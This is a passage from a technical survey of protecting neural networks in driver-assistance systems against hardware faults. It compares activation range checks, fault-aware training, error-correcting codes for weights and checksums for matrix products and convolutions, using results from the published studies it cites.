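A worst-case search shows whether a small fault can cause an accident at all, and under what conditions. STAFI's 76% rate of lane departures cannot go into a FIT calculation, because cosmic rays flip bits regardless of how harmful the fault would be or how heavy the traffic is. Zhao and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 53 billion possible double-bit faults in a production driver-assistance system. The search does not estimate how many of these are dangerous. A handful would add almost nothing to the average failure rate, but millions could matter a great deal.

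TIARA falls between these approaches. It selects the worst faults using a few still images, then tests them while driving, without adapting them to the traffic. Its figure of 0.2% to 0.9% is therefore not an average over random faults, and a search that also chose when the faults occur might find worse cases.

Worst-case faults are especially useful for testing countermeasures. If random faults almost never cause an accident, most test drives will end safely with or without protection, so the team will learn little from them. By injecting faults known to cause accidents, the team can use every drive to check whether the protection works. These faults are also relevant to attacks, since an attacker may be able to choose which bits to change.

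### Deciding what to protect

The first decision is how to divide protection between perception and the rest of the software. Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024), in *VAP*, injected bit flips into Autoware, an open-source driving system. In three small programs that calculate and check its driving commands, 20% to 80% of errors affected the final output. Errors in perception were much less likely to affect it. Yuan and Kurdahi also found that control faults were the most harmful and perception faults the least on their hardware.

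Perception still needs protection. Each of the control programs that Wan and colleagues measured ran for less than 0.1 milliseconds, while the camera detector ran for 42.2 milliseconds. If soft errors strike in proportion to run time, the detector would produce as many wrong outputs as the most vulnerable control program even if only 0.2% of its errors corrupted its output. Because the control programs are so short, duplicating them adds little computation, so a designer can protect them fully and focus most of the remaining effort on choosing which parts of the network to protect.

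Which part of the network to protect first depends on the driving function. For lane keeping with YOLOP, the lane-line head is the best place to start. For emergency braking, the team has to repeat the closed-loop test with pedestrians and the object-detection head. The backbone serves both functions, so it may be worth protecting even if the lane controller tolerates most of its errors.

A team that relies on the controller to absorb errors is using it as a safety mechanism and should test it as one. The tests should use the production controller, cover every speed the function allows, and include wet roads at night and other cars cutting in. If the backbone is safe only at 12 km/h, it needs further protection before the function can operate on a motorway.

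After adding protection, the team can repeat the random fault-injection campaign to see whether the average failure rate has fallen far enough. It should then repeat the driving tests with the known dangerous faults and run a new worst-case search on the protected network. The new search is needed because hardening the lane-line head may stop every fault on the old list, but a fault elsewhere can still steer the car out of its lane.

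## Limiting activation values and training the network to tolerate faults

Many of the most harmful bit flips described so far turn an ordinary number into an enormous one, which later layers spread across the image. A *range check* limits the damage by correcting any activation that falls outside the bounds recorded in fault-free runs. This takes far less computation than running the network twice. *Fault-aware training* exposes the network to errors while it is learning, so it depends less on any one group of values.

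### How a range check works

The most common activation function, *ReLU*, replaces negative values with zero and passes positive ones on unchanged. It has no upper limit, so a corrupted value of 10^38 goes straight through. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, closed this gap with a method called Ranger, which has four steps:

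1. Run the trained network on fault-free images and record the lowest and highest activation in each activation layer. Chen and colleagues used about 20% of the training images. For VGG16, a large image classifier, that meant 186,000 images and about an hour of computing.
2. Choose the bounds. By default, Ranger uses the recorded extremes. Some functions need no recording, such as tanh, whose output always lies between −1 and 1.
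3. Insert a check after each activation function, and after any pooling, reshaping or concatenation layer that directly follows it.
4. During driving, compare every checked value with its bounds. Ranger *clips* a value that falls outside, which means replacing it with the nearest bound. Other methods set it to zero or raise an alarm.

An example from the paper shows why step 3 includes pooling layers. One ReLU layer has an upper bound of 10, and a later one, after a convolution, has a bound of 1,000. A bit flip in the max-pooling layer between them turns a 2 into 1,026. If only the ReLU layers have checks, the convolution spreads the error before the second check, which only limits values to 1,000. But max-pooling never outputs a value larger than its largest input, so the bound of 10 applies to its output too. A check there reduces the faulty value to 10 before the convolution spreads it.

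### Clipping to the bound or setting to zero

In this example, a layer's activations have an upper bound of 10. A filter in the next layer multiplies three of these activations by 0.8, −0.2 and 0.5 and adds the products. The second activation is 3 and the third is 1, so together they contribute −0.1. The table shows the filter's output for three values of the first activation.

| First activation | Correct result | No check | Clipped to 10 | Set to zero |
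|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, which a bit flip turns into 1.7 × 10^38 | 0.3 | 1.4 × 10^38 | 7.9 | −0.1 |
| 9, which a bit flip turns into 144 | 7.1 | 115.1 | 7.9 | −0.1 |
| 11, a valid but unusually high value | 8.7 | 8.7 | 7.9 | −0.1 |

In the first row, clipping keeps the value from becoming huge but still gives the next layer strong evidence for a pattern that is not in the image. Setting the value to zero is almost correct there. In the other two rows, clipping is nearly correct, while setting the value to zero erases a pattern that is in the image.

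The better correction therefore depends on how large the activation was before the fault, and the size of the error can help estimate it. In FP32, the top exponent bit is 0 only for numbers smaller than 2. If flipping that bit has produced a very large value, the original must have been small, so zero is a good guess.

Corrupted weights are a further reason to set out-of-bound values to zero rather than clip them to the bound. One enormous weight can push a whole feature map over the bound, and clipping then fills the map with 10s, as if the filter had found its pattern everywhere. Filling the map with zeros instead treats the pattern as absent, which is more often correct.

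### What Ranger and FT-ClipAct achieved

Chen and colleagues tested Ranger on six image classifiers and on two networks, NVIDIA's Dave and one from Comma, that calculate a steering angle from a camera image. They flipped single bits in the results of the networks' operations, which were 32-bit fixed-point numbers.

| Network | Silent errors without Ranger | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers (average) | 14.92% | 0.44% |
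| Comma | 24.98% | 0.49% |
| Dave, angle in radians | 20.42% | 7.35% |
| Dave, retrained to give degrees | 22.54% | about 4.5% |

The paper's headline result for steering is a fall from 23.76% to 2.49%. The 23.76% is the average for Comma and the retrained Dave, and the 4.5% in the table is derived from the 2.49%. With the original Dave, the average would have fallen only from 22.7% to 3.9%. Chen and colleagues attribute the original Dave's weaker result to the arctangent at the end of the network, which they found sensitive to small deviations.

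The steering results also depend on a lenient definition of success. The study measured how often the angle was wrong by more than each of four thresholds (15°, 30°, 60° and 120°) and averaged the four rates. In one example, a fault changed the angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and Ranger restored it to 156.91°. But a remaining error of 10° would also have counted as a success, although Bolchini and colleagues treated an error of 5° as unusable for the same Comma network.

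Ranger added 0.53% to the number of floating-point operations and about 2.4% to the measured run time, which rose from 9.41 to 9.64 milliseconds on average. The new run time is still well under the 50 milliseconds that a car processing 20 frames per second has for each frame.

These results cover only faults in arithmetic units and pipeline registers. Chen and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory, and ignored control logic because it takes up little of the chip. They also left out the network's last layer, where range checks did not help. That layer's values are the network's output, so a wrong score can do harm without being unusually large. They suggest duplicating that layer, which is small.

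*FT-ClipAct* (2019) addresses faults in the memory that holds the weights, including permanent faults, which Ranger's tests left out. It replaces each ReLU with a version that outputs zero above a threshold, and injects faults layer by layer to find the threshold that best preserves accuracy. This threshold can be lower than the highest activation seen in normal operation. The test networks were AlexNet and VGG-16, trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small everyday images. The paper gives no figure for run-time overhead.

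*FitAct* (2021) gives every neuron a separate activation bound and compares this method with Ranger and FT-ClipAct. Faults reduced the accuracy of an unprotected VGG16 on CIFAR-10 to around 10%, no better than random guessing among the ten classes. Accuracy fell substantially at fault rates above 10⁻⁷ with Ranger and above 10⁻⁶ with FT-ClipAct, but remained acceptable at 10⁻⁵ with *FitAct*.

If these rates are shares of stored bits, they are extremely high for soft errors. YOLOP's 254 megabits of weights would contain about 25, 250 and 2,500 wrong bits at once, whereas cosmic rays would flip one bit in about 22 years of continuous operation. The comparison is therefore more relevant to memory that is wearing out or running at too low a voltage.

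### The 2021 safety case

A manufacturer needs an argument that range checks reduce risk, as well as a lower error rate. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built a prototype of one. For each type of fault, they define the probability of a loss as

P(loss) = P(failure) × [(1 − P(detection)) + (1 − P(mitigation))]

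The total risk is the sum of these probabilities, each multiplied by the severity of the outcome. A range check cannot change how often faults occur, so the argument depends on detection, mitigation and severity.

Geissler and colleagues tested detection by flipping single bits in the FP32 weights and activations of ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. Between 98.9% and 100% of the silent errors that changed the classification triggered at least one check. Almost all of the errors caused by weight faults came from flips of the top exponent bit. The checks also fired when the classification was still correct. This happened most often for activation faults in VGG-16, where it made up 18% of the alarms that did not involve an infinity or NaN.

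One study compared clipping and zeroing with three new corrections. The best of the three, Backflip, estimates the value an activation had before the fault. It replaces activations more than 2^64 times the bound with zero, those between twice and 2^64 times the bound with 2, and those that exceed the bound by less with the bound itself.

Zeroing and Backflip performed best. When faults occurred only in the sign and exponent bits, they cut silent errors by a factor of more than 50 for weight faults and more than 38 for activation faults. Clipping was much less effective against weight faults, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. In fault-free runs, activations reached 360 in VGG-16 and 170 in AlexNet, compared with 45 in ResNet-50, so a feature map full of clipped values may have done more damage in those two networks.

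Chen and colleagues had rejected zeroing because it made VGG16 misclassify three of five inputs. These five were apparently the only images, out of 50,000 in the validation set, in which a valid activation exceeded its bound. If so, zeroing caused only three errors in 50,000 images, so it does little harm if the bounds are loose. The two studies are therefore compatible. Zeroing corrects faults better, but clipping does less harm when the check flags a valid activation.

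To assess severity, Geissler and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 on traffic-camera images with 11 classes, such as pedestrian, bike, car and background. They called an error critical if it made a road user seem less vulnerable, for example by classifying a pedestrian as a car. This confusion made up about a fifth of the critical errors from weight faults, and zeroing or Backflip prevented more than 99% of them. For the most frequent critical confusions from activation faults, such as classifying a pedestrian as background, they prevented more than 91%. The checks reduced critical errors at least roughly in proportion to errors overall.

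On ImageNet, a large set of everyday photographs, the checks barely reduced the number of infinities and NaNs after single faults. A car would still need to repeat the calculation or switch to a fallback when either appeared.

### Phantom objects in transformer-based detectors

All of those networks consisted mainly of convolutional layers. In a transformer, *self-attention* blocks combine information from distant parts of the image, so one error can affect predictions everywhere. These blocks contain large linear layers with no ReLU after them, and Ranger and FT-ClipAct place no checks there. The blocks also contain a softmax function, which turns scores into shares that add up to 1, but bounding its output in the same way would reduce accuracy.

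In an example from *Global Clipper*, a single bit flip in the 50th self-attention layer of DINO-DETR, a detector with 48 million parameters, filled the output with phantom objects. The earlier checks removed only some of them. The paper's method also checks the linear layers inside the attention blocks and sets infinities, NaNs and out-of-range values to zero, which removed every phantom object in this example.

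The full study covered two transformer-based detectors and three datasets, including KITTI's street scenes and BDD100K's driving images. Without protection, single bit flips corrupted the detections in up to about 6% of images. In DINO-DETR, the new checks reduced this to nearly 0% for activation faults and less than about 3% for weight faults. On KITTI, weight faults cut average precision from 86.9 to 81.6, and the checks restored it. The study flipped only sign and exponent bits, which are 9 of the 32. If flips in the other bits are harmless, a random flip would corrupt the detections in fewer than 2% of images even without protection.

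Lite-DETR, a lighter detector with a different type of attention block, needed a mixture of zeroing after activation functions and clipping in the linear layers, which cut the rate for activation faults from 4.5% to 0.5%. A team should therefore test both corrections in each type of layer, even if its network looks similar to one already tested.

### Deciding where to put the checks

Each detector has 12 attention blocks with four linear layers each. *Global Clipper* found that checking only two of the four, the value and output projections, protected DINO-DETR about as well as checking all of them. However, the experiments injected errors only into the first linear layer of a block, so a team would need to repeat the test with faults in the other three.

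The same approach works for a whole network. The team first adds checks everywhere and measures the rate of critical errors with its chosen fault models. It then removes checks one at a time, starting with the layers it ranked least vulnerable, and leaves a check out only if the rate stays the same. Checks may achieve little in the last layers of a head, as Chen and colleagues found for the final layer of their networks. This matters for YOLOP because faults in its lane-line head moved the simulated car more than faults in any other part.

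Designers also have to choose how many activations share a bound. Ranger uses one bound per layer, so a feature map that never exceeds 2 may share a limit of 45 with a map that has much larger values. A corrupted value of 40 in the first map would then pass. Separate bounds for each feature map would catch it.

*FitAct* goes further and sets a bound for each neuron. A layer with 64 feature maps of 100 × 100 cells then needs 640,000 bounds instead of 64, and the chip has to store and protect them all. In a driving network, these bounds could also depend on where objects appeared in the training images. If pedestrians rarely stood at the far left, the bounds there might be too low for a pedestrian who stands there.

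### How tight should the bounds be?

Lower bounds catch smaller errors but also alter more valid activations. Chen and colleagues measured this with the retrained Dave network, setting each bound to cover all, 99.9%, 99% or 98% of the recorded activations. The table shows the steering error without faults.

| Share of activations covered | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.65° | 6.07° |
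| 99.9% | 2.88° | 8.57° |
| 99% | 4.08° | 12.37° |
| 98% | 4.88° | 13.94° |

Setting the bound to cover 99.9% of activation values instead of 100% reduced silent errors from about 4.5% to 2.9%, and those above 120° from 2.23% to 0.27%. It also raised the average error by 9% and the root-mean-square error, which gives large errors more weight, by 41%. Chen and colleagues call this loss of accuracy marginal, but the extra error must be concentrated in a few frames, where the tighter bound makes the steering much worse.

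This is a poor trade for most cars because the bound affects every frame, while a soft error may occur once in years. If the network was trained without a bound, the highest recorded activation is the safer bound to use.

Valid activations will sometimes exceed even this bound, as they did in VGG16 for 5 of 50,000 images. At the same rate, a camera network running at 20 frames per second would have about seven such frames an hour, probably in bursts because neighbouring frames are similar. The earlier estimate for YOLOP was one flipped weight in about 190,000 hours, so there would be more than a million false alarms for each flipped weight.

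An isolated out-of-range value is therefore almost certainly valid, and the car should correct it without stopping or warning the driver. A flipped weight, however, can trigger the same check repeatedly as the scene changes. The software could respond by reloading the weights. If the alarms continue, the fault is probably permanent, and the software could switch to a backup.

The data used to set the bounds should include night, rain, low sun and crowded crossings. The team can then count out-of-range values on a separate set of fault-free drives and look at the images that caused them. If those images show rare but important scenes, the team should raise the bounds.

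### Faults that range checks miss

The main objection to range checks is that researchers have mostly tested them with the faults they catch best. Bit flips in floating-point numbers often produce huge values, but in the gate-level simulations by Tung and colleagues, about half of the wrong values were zeros and nearly all the rest were ordinary numbers. Zero is within the bounds of any ReLU layer, so range checks miss it. Even a simple bit flip can shrink a value to almost zero if it clears the top exponent bit of an FP32 activation of 2 or more.

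One argument for range checks is that the most common errors are not necessarily the most harmful. In the tests by Geissler and colleagues, flips that triggered no check changed the classification in at most about 0.02% of cases, so the networks easily tolerated the loss of a single activation. Likewise, when warp-wide faults hit YOLOv3, random values did far more harm than zeros. Real particle strikes provide some evidence too. Fernandes dos Santos, Cavagnero and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Deep Neural Network Reliability via Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training*, cite neutron-beam tests in which SmartPooling, a filter that restricts values in pooling layers, covered 85.9% of critical errors.

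Results from driving scenes are less encouraging. In *Transient Fault Tolerant Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Iurada, Cavagnero and colleagues (2024) tested DeepLabV3, a network that labels every pixel. They multiplied rows, columns and blocks of activations by a random factor, so some wrong values could stay within the normal range. Their own check, ReLUMax, records the highest activation during training and later sets anything above it to zero. They counted an error as critical if it changed at least 1% of the pixels or made a class appear or disappear.

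ReLUMax reduced critical errors from 19.2% to 5.3% of injections on the synthetic street scenes of GTA5, and from 23.1% to 13.0% on the real street scenes of Cityscapes. These reductions of 73% and 44% are useful, but far smaller than the 38-fold and 50-fold reductions for single bit flips.

The value of a range check therefore depends on the fault:

| Fault | Protection from a range check |
|---|---|
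| Flipped or stuck bit in a stored FP32 value | Strong, because nearly all harmful cases produce huge values |
| Flipped bit in a stored 8-bit value | Weak, because the format already limits the value |
| Soft error in arithmetic or scheduling | Partial: it catches large values but misses plausible ones |
| Permanent fault in an arithmetic unit | Partial, and whatever it misses recurs in every frame |
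| Permanent fault in control logic | Weak, because many of the wrong values are zeros |

A bounds check is more useful on the wider registers where the chip adds up products than on 8-bit values. Engineers usually choose the scale of an 8-bit format from the same recorded activations that would set the bounds, so the largest number it can store is often close to the bound already. Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to work with 8-bit numbers, but the smallest format they tested had 16 bits. With that format, Ranger reduced silent errors from 15.11% to 0.93%.

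The objection is largely right for permanent faults. Esposito, Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening*, also warn that tests which ignore the hardware may give misleading results for this kind of software protection.

### DieHardNet: building tolerance into the network

Adding a tight bound on activation values to a trained network reduces its accuracy. If the bound is present from the start of training, the network can learn to work within it. Cavagnero, dos Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Transient-Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead*, used this idea in a modified image classifier, which the 2025 study extended and named DieHardNet. DieHardNet differs from the standard ResNet44 in four ways.

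*ReLU6* is a bounded activation function that works like ReLU but replaces any value above 6 with 6. Weights and convolution results can still exceed 6.

Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using averages learned in training, usually comes between the convolution and the activation function. DieHardNet applies its activation function, ReLU6, before batch normalisation. Otherwise, the extreme values injected during training would distort the learned averages and make the network less accurate even without a fault.

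During training, the software picks a random layer for each batch of images and corrupts that layer's output for 75% of them. It multiplies a block of activations by a random factor, and the maximum factor grows as training proceeds. Over 100 passes through 50,000 images, this injects 3.75 million errors. When the researchers corrupted the output for every image, training failed to converge.

**A filter for NaNs.** ReLU6 does not stop a NaN, so the 2025 version removes NaNs separately.

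Corrupting single values during training did not make the network more reliable, but corrupting only blocks worked as well as corrupting a mixture of single values, lines and blocks.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested what each change contributed by corrupting convolution outputs and measuring the loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table gives the loss in percentage points.

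| Version | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet44 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| ReLU6 | 10.6 | 13.6 |
| ReLU6 and fault-aware training | 9.4 | 11.8 |
| ReLU6 and new layer order | 7.7 | 10.5 |
| All three | 5.9 | 7.5 |

Fault-aware training helped only modestly. Added to ReLU6 alone, it recovered 1.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 on CIFAR-100. With the new layer order in place, it recovered 1.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.0 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, more than half of the total gain came from replacing ReLU with ReLU6.

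### Gains and costs

The abstract of the 2025 paper reports that DieHardNet reduces critical errors by up to 100 times. That figure comes from tests on CIFAR-10, in which faults injected into machine instructions changed the predicted class in 10.65% of runs for the standard network and 0.10% for DieHardNet. But 0.10% is only two errors in 2,000 injections, so the true factor could be much lower or higher. On CIFAR-100, the rate fell from 10.53% to 1.80%, a factor of about six.

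The gains were smaller under a neutron beam. On an older NVIDIA Pascal GPU, critical errors fell by a factor of 3.5. On a newer Ampere GPU, they fell by a factor of 2.7 with ECC and 1.2 without it. The gap is probably due in part to the beam also reaching circuits that the injection tool does not.

The paper's comparison with other methods lists a coverage of 93.22% for DieHardNet, calculated by comparing its critical errors with its tolerable ones. Compared with the standard network, DieHardNet prevented about 63% of critical errors on the Ampere GPU with ECC, a 2.7-fold reduction.

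The changes did not noticeably slow the network. In the 2022 version, injecting errors lengthened training from about 50 to 70 minutes, and accuracy without faults fell from 92.23% to 91.31% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.53% to 69.48% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 drop means 92 more mistakes in 10,000 images. The NaN filter increased the use of registers by 16.4%, which exposes more of them to particle strikes. The researchers suggest this is why tolerable errors rose by 35% on the Ampere GPU without ECC.

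DieHardNet's largest practical drawback may be that it requires training from scratch. The weights would all be different, so a manufacturer would have to repeat much of its testing on the new network, including the vulnerability ranking.

It is also unclear how well the method transfers to driving. Iurada and colleagues combined ReLU6 with fault-aware training in DeepLabV3. On GTA5, critical errors fell from 19.2% to 10.9%, but on Cityscapes the drop from 23.1% to 21.9% was within the margin of error. In the worst Cityscapes case, the people in the scene disappeared from the hardened network's output, while a network using ReLUMax still located them.

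Iurada and colleagues did not fully test DieHardNet, because they started from a pre-trained network and did not use the new layer order, which had made fault-aware training more effective on CIFAR. A fixed limit of 6 may also be unsuitable for some networks. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (2025), a study of driving-scene segmentation, notes that the activation function also affects how well a network trains and how far engineers can compress it.

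For a finished FP32 driving network, recorded bounds are the better first step because they need no retraining and reduced critical errors more on both sets of street scenes. A team training a new network can compare ReLU6, the new layer order and recorded bounds on its own driving data. None of these methods reliably restores a block of activations that a faulty scheduler has set to zero. Detecting this fault requires a check on the calculation itself.

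## Error-correcting codes for weights and checksums for calculations

To catch errors that range checks miss, a system needs redundant information about the correct values. It can store this information as an error-correcting code (ECC) next to the weights in memory, and calculate it as a checksum alongside each matrix product.

### How a code finds a flipped bit

The simplest code is a *parity bit*, an extra bit chosen so that the total number of 1s is even. The 8-bit weight 64 is 01000000 in binary, which contains one 1, so its parity bit is 1. If any of the nine bits flips, the total becomes odd and the memory controller detects an error. But it can't identify which bit flipped, and if a second bit flips, the total is even again and the error goes undetected.

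A common code for memory is SECDED (single error correction, double error detection). Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025) describe how it works in *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*. The bits of a word are numbered from 1. Positions that are powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) hold check bits, and the others hold data. Each check bit stores the parity of the data bits whose positions include that power of two in binary. Position 6 is 4 + 2, so the check bits at positions 4 and 2 cover it. If the bit at position 6 flips, exactly those two checks fail, and the sum of their positions, 6, is the position of the flipped bit.

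If two bits flip, the position checks would point to the wrong bit, so the code adds one more parity bit for the whole word. A single flip changes the overall parity, but two flips leave it unchanged. If the position checks fail while the overall parity is correct, the controller detects a double error, which it cannot correct. Three flips are more dangerous because they change the overall parity just as one flip does. The controller may then flip a fourth bit and report the word as corrected.

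Longer words need proportionally fewer check bits:

| Data bits per word | Check bits | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 62.5% |
| 16 | 6 | 37.5% |
| 32 | 7 | 21.9% |
| 64 | 8 | 12.5% |

With 64-bit words, protecting YOLOP's 254 megabits of weights would take about 32 megabits of extra memory. Each word would hold two 32-bit weights or eight 8-bit weights, and the code could correct only one flipped bit per word.

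A single event that flips several bits at once is a greater concern than two independent soft errors, which will almost never strike the same word within a car's lifetime. In *Aspis*, Schmedding, Yang and colleagues cite a field study of DDR4, a recent type of main memory, in which multi-bit faults were as common as single-bit ones. Stronger codes such as Chipkill can correct multi-bit faults, but Schmedding and colleagues consider the cost prohibitive.

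### What to do when the code cannot correct the error

By default, the program stops when the memory reports a double error, so a driverless car needs a backup ready to take over.

If the memory cell still works, a second option is to reload the weight from a clean copy. The copy is usually in flash memory, which also degrades with age, so it needs its own error-correcting code.

The third option is to set the damaged weight to zero. Raji and colleagues tested this on the digit classifier LeNet, whose 80,680 weights were stored as 16-bit numbers. The table shows the median accuracy when every bit had the same chance of flipping.

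| Share of bits flipped | No protection | SECDED | SECDED and zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 23.3% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.8% | 66.5% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 14.0% |

At one flip in 1,000 bits, only about ten weights would contain two flips. Leaving those ten in place lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while zeroing them caused almost no loss. Zeroing raised the area overhead only slightly, from 47% for SECDED alone to 47.5%.

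At one flip in 100, about 40 weights would contain three or more flips, which the code can mistake for a single error. Limiting the test to two flips per weight raised accuracy at this rate from 14.0% to 98.7%. The paper's headline claim of a 300% improvement over ordinary ECC relies on the same limit. At one flip in ten, accuracy was 30.9% with zeroing and 10.0% without it, but only because the limit kept about a fifth of the weights from having three or more flips.

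These error rates are far above anything cosmic rays would cause in a car, and LeNet is much simpler than a detector. The result still supports zeroing as an emergency measure, since most trained weights are close to zero. Zeroing is less suitable for the gammas in batch normalisation, because a zero gamma removes a channel's entire signal. A car could set an ordinary weight to zero for the current frame and reload it before the next.

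### Protecting only the most critical weights

When memory lacks ECC, software can protect weights by storing extra copies. With three copies of every weight, a majority vote can correct any number of flips in one copy, but this triples the memory needed. Schmedding and colleagues therefore developed Aspis, a software library that ranks weights by Taylor score and adds redundant data only for the highest-ranked ones.

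Testing every weight by fault injection would be impractical. The convolutional layers of OpenPilot contain 5.8 million weights, and those of Baidu's Apollo driving software contain 74 million. For OpenPilot alone, there are about 2.9 billion ways to flip two bits in the same weight. (The paper gives 5.8 billion, which counts each pair twice.)

Schmedding and colleagues found that full triplication either used too much memory or slowed the network significantly. They report that Aspis lets a team trade reliability against speed and makes networks more resilient than earlier methods do. Unlike full protection, it leaves the low-ranked weights exposed. The tests with OpenPilot showed that the Taylor score is an imperfect guide to driving hazards, so a team should inject faults into the unprotected weights before relying on the selection.

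Storing two extra copies of the top 5% of weights takes 10% more memory, while SECDED with 64-bit words takes 12.5% more and protects all the weights. Selective copying uses more memory than SECDED once it covers more than 6.25% of the weights. It therefore makes most sense on chips without ECC, or as a second layer of protection for a few weights in which a multi-bit error would be especially harmful.

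### Codes hidden in the weights

The lowest bits of a weight hardly affect the network's output, so some methods use them to store the code. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) compares several of these methods. *Weight nulling*, from 2017, replaces one bit of each weight with a parity bit and neutralises any weight that fails the check. With this method, a small image classifier lost no accuracy when one bit in 10,000 was flipped.

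*Stegano-ECC*, published in 2026, uses the weights' low bits to store a code that can correct the important bits. On the classifier ResNet-50, accuracy stayed at 75% with one flip per million bits but fell by 45 percentage points with one per 10,000. On the smaller MobileNetV2, accuracy fell by 15 points at the higher rate.

Another 2026 method protects the most sensitive bits of 32-bit weights. One version corrects errors and needs 31.25% more resources, while the other only detects them and needs no extra resources. With one flip per 10,000 bits, MobileNetV2 lost 0.9 points of accuracy with correction and 3.4 with detection alone. ResNet-18 lost 3.6 and 7.8 points. Both tests used aerial and satellite images, so the size of the benefit may differ for street scenes.

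Cano-Páez and colleagues object that this kind of storage is not free, because if a network can do without its lowest bits, a designer could remove them and use a smaller memory. That is a fair criticism for a new chip, but a team with a finished chip that has no ECC may have no better place to put the code. In an 8-bit network, compression has already removed most of the spare bits.

### Recognising a damaged network by its output

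Cano-Páez and colleagues take a different approach that leaves the weights unchanged. A classifier computes a score for each class before choosing a label, and similar classes tend to score highly together. A damaged network can produce an unusual combination of scores. In one example, a flipped bit made a digit classifier read a 5 as a 7, but the scores for the other digits still followed the typical pattern for a 5.

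ESupNNet is a small second network that learns to recognise such mismatches. Half of its training examples are misclassifications caused by bit flips, and the rest are correct classifications, some from damaged networks. It adds between 0.3% and 1.1% to the number of parameters. The table shows how it performed with five image classifiers.

| Protected network | Fault-induced errors caught | Correct results flagged |
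|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.3% | 3.8% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 95.4% | 2.6% |
| MobileNetV3-S | 91.5% | 12.0% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 93.7% | 7.2% |
| MNASNet | 94.2% | 7.6% |

When ESupNNet raises an alarm, the researchers recommend reloading the weights and running the image again. A car would have to do this far too often, because at 20 frames per second even the lowest false-alarm rate would mean about 1,900 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. The software could wait for several alarms in a row before reloading, but false alarms may come in runs too, as they do with range checks.

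The tests also excluded images that the undamaged network misclassified, so it is unclear how ESupNNet would respond to ordinary mistakes, which are much more common on the road than bit flips. The researchers also did not test an object detector, which produces many boxes instead of one set of class scores. ESupNNet could provide useful extra evidence when memory has no other protection, but its false alarms make it unsuitable for triggering a reload or an emergency stop by itself.

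### Checking a matrix product

A correct weight is no help if the chip multiplies it wrongly. Most of the arithmetic in a network consists of matrix products, and a checksum can test a whole product with much less work than repeating it. Take

Multiplying A = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] by B = [[5, 6], [7, 8]] gives C = [[19, 22], [43, 50]].

1. Add up the columns of A to get [4, 6].
2. Multiply this row by B. The result is [4 × 5 + 6 × 7, 4 × 6 + 6 × 8] = [62, 72].
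3. Add up the columns of C. They give 19 + 43 = 62 and 22 + 50 = 72, so the product passes.
4. Do the same for the rows. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and A multiplied by these gives 41 and 93. The rows of C also add up to 41 and 93.

Now suppose a fault turns 43 into 47. The first column adds up to 66 instead of 62, and the second row to 97 instead of 93. Both are off by 4, so the error is where that column and row cross, and subtracting 4 corrects it.

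*V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) describes a way to locate the error using rows alone. A second checksum multiplies each entry by its column number before adding. For the second row, the correct weighted sum is 43 × 1 + 50 × 2 = 143, and the faulty one is 147. Dividing the weighted difference of 4 by the ordinary difference of 4 gives 1, the number of the faulty column. If the fault had instead turned 50 into 54, the weighted difference would have been 8, and dividing it by 4 would have given 2.

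If the software only needs to detect an error, one number is enough. Kosaian and Rashmi (2021), in *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs*, multiply the column sums of A by the row sums of B. Here this gives 4 × 11 + 6 × 15 = 134, which is also the sum of all four entries of C.

Checksums save more computation as the matrices get larger. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices takes a billion multiplications, while multiplying the column sums of the first by the second takes a million.

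Correction works less well than detection because a single fault can corrupt many results. When a row contains several errors, the simple formula gives the wrong position. Errors of +4 and −4 in the same row cancel out in the row sum, although the column sums would still reveal them. *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (Hari, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) therefore recommends detecting the error and running the operation again. This suits the tile-sized errors that scheduler faults cause on GPUs, if the fault is temporary.

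### Extending checksums to convolutions

A convolution also consists of multiplications and additions, so the same principle applies. Suppose one filter has the weights [1, 2], another has [3, −1], and both process the inputs 2 and 1. Their outputs are 4 and 5. Adding the filters gives [4, 1], which outputs 9, the sum of 4 and 5. In a real layer, the summed filter produces an additional feature map, and each of its cells must equal the sum of the corresponding cells in all the other maps.

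Hari and colleagues compared this method with one that also sums the inputs. The second method multiplies the summed filters by the summed inputs and compares the result with the sum of all the layer's outputs. It locates errors less precisely, but it does not enlarge the convolution, and it also detects inputs that change between the summing and the convolution.

An additional filter should add little work to a layer that already has 64, but NVIDIA's software library ran efficiently only with multiples of eight filters, and adding eight doubled the run time of some layers. The enlarged convolutions took 42% longer in the classifier VGG16, but only 2% and 10% longer in two versions of the network from which engineers had removed unimportant filters.

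The method with both sums added an estimated 6% to 23% to the run time on the Jetson AGX Xavier, compared with at least 100% for running everything twice. The researchers could not change NVIDIA's closed software, so they measured the checks separately and added the times together. An integrated version could perform differently.

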